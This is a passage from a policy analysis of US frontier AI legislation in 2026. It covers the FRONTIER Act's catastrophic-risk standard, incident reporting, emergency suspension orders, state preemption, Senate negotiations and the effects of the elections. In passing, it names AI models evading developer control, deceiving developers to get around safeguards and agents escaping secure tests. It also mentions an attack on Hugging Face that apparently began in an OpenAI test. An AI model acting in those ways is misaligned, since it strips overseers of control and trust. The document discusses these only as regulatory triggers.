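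The standard for passing is weaker than it first appears. A developer must reduce catastrophic risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh what remains, considering the probability and size of both. If a model would bring $200 billion in benefits but had a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected loss would be $100 billion. On a simple reading, the model would pass, although few people would accept a 1 percent chance of such a disaster. Regulators might interpret the standard more strictly. As written, it would suit an accelerationist, who expects enormous benefits, much better than someone who considers some risks unacceptable regardless of the benefits.

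King praises this flexibility in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. He works for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technological progress, and argues that a law with detailed technical standards would soon be out of date. Safety groups share some of that concern but would probably still want a firmer limit on how much catastrophic risk anyone may accept on the public's behalf.

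### Incident reports and emergency orders

A risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Safety groups had struggled for years to interest Congress in the last category.

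Developers would have to report any loss of control, any theft of model weights, and any case where a model deceived its developer to get around safeguards. The deception rule exempts tests designed to provoke such behaviour, but the loss-of-control rule has no such exemption. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack even though it began in a test. This is uncertain because the bill does not define loss of control.

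The Commerce Secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Each violation would cost up to $10 million a day. This power is much narrower than the general halt that the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have allowed.

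This section would also benefit industry, because federal officials could restrict a model on these grounds only through it. They would have to give and defend their reasons, which the Commerce Department had not done when it issued its June order against Anthropic.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, which compares the two versions, describes the bill as still mainly about letting government see what developers are doing, but with "a big stick attached". The attack on Hugging Face probably did not prompt these emergency powers, because the sponsors' summary was ready by 21 July and the printed text by 22 July, the same week that the attack became public. The sponsors had already had several weeks to consider such powers after the June order against Anthropic and the criticism of the first draft.

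### Preemption and the matching of requests to results

The July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect minors, regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws. The clause targeted frontier safety laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. It is narrower than the June version, but the section-by-section summary mentions no three-year limit, so states might have lost less power but for a longer time.

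| Subject | June draft | July bill | Who wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Annual revenue above $500 million | Three tiers based on computation, revenue and AI spending | Safety groups wanted all frontier laboratories in; venture capital firms wanted start-ups out |
| Audits | Every six months | Yearly, plus continuous assessment of the largest developers | Safety groups and some large developers |
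| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger | Also cover catastrophic risks from a large developer's internal use | Safety groups |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees | No provision | ARI and Encode |
| State laws | Three-year block on rules about development | Block on three kinds of frontier rule | Trade associations and Andreessen Horowitz |

Large developers and safety advocates agreed more on some of these subjects than their campaigns suggested. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, said both already supported disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing. NetChoice, which had attacked the audits in the June draft, evidently did not speak for every frontier developer.

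The changes between June and July are the best evidence in the record that outside groups influenced legislation. Critics asked for narrower preemption and got it within seven weeks. Cosponsor Scott Peters credited "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside audits of AI companies, described substantial engagement with the sponsors in a release carried by Capitol Releases. Both had reasons to praise the process, but the text did change in the direction critics had requested.

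Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was only partly satisfied. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. Whistleblowers matter here because the government would depend heavily on what companies chose to tell it, and an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that an incident went unreported.

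### How far Obernolte had moved

Obernolte's sponsorship of the FRONTIER Act was less of a reversal than it looks, because he had been consistent on licensing. The act licenses auditors rather than models, and a developer could release a model without permission unless the government issued an emergency order. His view of the danger changed more. In 2024 he had joked about evil robots, and two years later he introduced a bill that listed a model evading human control as a possible cause of catastrophe. That doesn't mean he expects an AI takeover, since a system could escape and do a billion dollars of damage without taking over the world.

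Anthropic's Mythos model, which had alarmed the White House in April, may have prompted Obernolte's change. The Hugging Face attack could not have, because it became public more than a month after he released the June draft. He also had a political reason to change, since two attempts at preemption without federal safety rules had failed and a third needed support from Democrats like Trahan. When he introduced the bill, he promised protection from catastrophic risk and "clear rules of the road" for developers. The industry had wanted something close to the second promise from him all along.

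### The incidents of summer 2026 and the Senate talks

Members of Congress began citing the Hugging Face attack immediately. Two cosponsors of the FRONTIER Act commented on it. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire". Safety advocates no longer had to begin with a hypothetical example, and they had at least a partial answer to Lieu's 2024 question about the specific harm.

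The larger change was in the Senate. In autumn 2025, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Neither senator had the power to bring the bill to a vote. By September 2026, the negotiators included Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chairman Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar for the Democrats.

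Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, describes the negotiators' plan. Developers would have a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was meeting this duty and could send government auditors to test its products. The negotiators were also discussing what role federal courts would play if the government wanted to block an unsafe model. States would lose the power to enforce their own laws on certain risks. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

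In 2025, Cruz had tried to remove state laws without replacing them with federal rules. A year later he was discussing government power over the release of models. But he would still have got some preemption, so he may have been offering more to reach the same goal.

OpenAI called publicly for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, but it had already published a plan for federal regulation on 2 June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) summarises the plan, which proposed "reverse federalism", meaning that Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Sam Altman met congressional leaders the week the plan was published. OpenAI had opposed parts of those state laws in 2025, but a single federal version would be easier to comply with than several state ones.

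The September appeal nevertheless weakened the familiar argument that mandatory rules would set lawmakers against the whole industry, since one of its largest companies was asking for such rules. Safety groups could cite this in meetings, but they would also have reason to check the details, because a company that asks for regulation usually wants a particular kind.

The appeal didn't produce a bill. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a "rocky road ahead" after Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, raised concerns. On 14 September, Trump said that existing law gave the government adequate tools. Senators left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive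 package.

Cantwell wanted a stricter law, and on 7 October she proposed that NIST write safety standards for dangerous models and that developers pass independent audits before release. She named loss of human control and agents escaping from secure tests among the risks, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. She also wanted an emergency line to China for serious AI incidents, like the Cold War link to Moscow. Her plan was close to the demands in the safety coalition's letter of 16 September. The coalition may have strengthened her position but cannot have created it, because she had objected to the Senate talks a week before the letter appeared.

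Bills on children moved more easily. The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the CHATBOT Act, which its chairman, Cruz, wrote with the Democrat Brian Schatz to give parents more control over children's use of chatbots. EIN Presswire's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* lists ARI and Encode among the bill's supporters, alongside religious and conservative groups. Cruz could reach agreement on chatbots but not on frontier models, surely in part because the chatbot bill didn't require him to settle how much power government should have over the largest AI companies.

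### After the elections

In the House, Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Bills containing most of the rest of the June draft cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act had been referred to two committees but had gone no further, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

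Then Democrats won both chambers. In the NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Public support for regulation predated the campaign, so neither side's election advertising can be credited with creating it. Early in 2026, a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65 percent of Americans, and 53 percent of Republicans, thought government had done too little to regulate AI.

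The election changed the FRONTIER Act within weeks. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that replaced its restriction on states with floor preemption. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, for example, New York could keep its stricter 72-hour deadline. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she also planned wider incident reporting and new audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

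Safety groups had asked for a floor since at least the summer, and ARI had run ads in Trahan's state against a ban on state laws. Trahan kept preemption in the July bill despite that pressure and dropped the restriction on stricter laws only after her party won the House, so the new majority is the simplest explanation for the change. She no longer needed as much Republican support to pass a bill there, and many Democrats had disliked preemption from the start. ARI and its allies probably helped by making the idea of a floor familiar and giving her a coalition ready to support it.

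The industry's position had weakened considerably. It had wanted a light national standard to replace state laws, but the leading House bill would impose heavier federal duties and leave stricter state ones in place. Support for export controls was also recovering. In November, House leaders of both parties backed using the defence bill to limit chip sales to China, a year after Congress had dropped a similar measure. A scandal involving Nvidia and a customer accused of supplying restricted chips to China had increased support for the limits, so safety groups could again claim only part of the credit.

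About two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November to help write bills and quickly investigate AI malfunctions. Some of the new majority's incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special committee on AI because they wanted to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Schumer won another term as Democratic leader on 1 December against a challenger who had supported a joint committee on AI.

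Trump's opposition could matter more than any of these disputes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate. Even if every Democrat voted for Trahan's bill, she would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Obernolte did not yet support the bill at the start of December.
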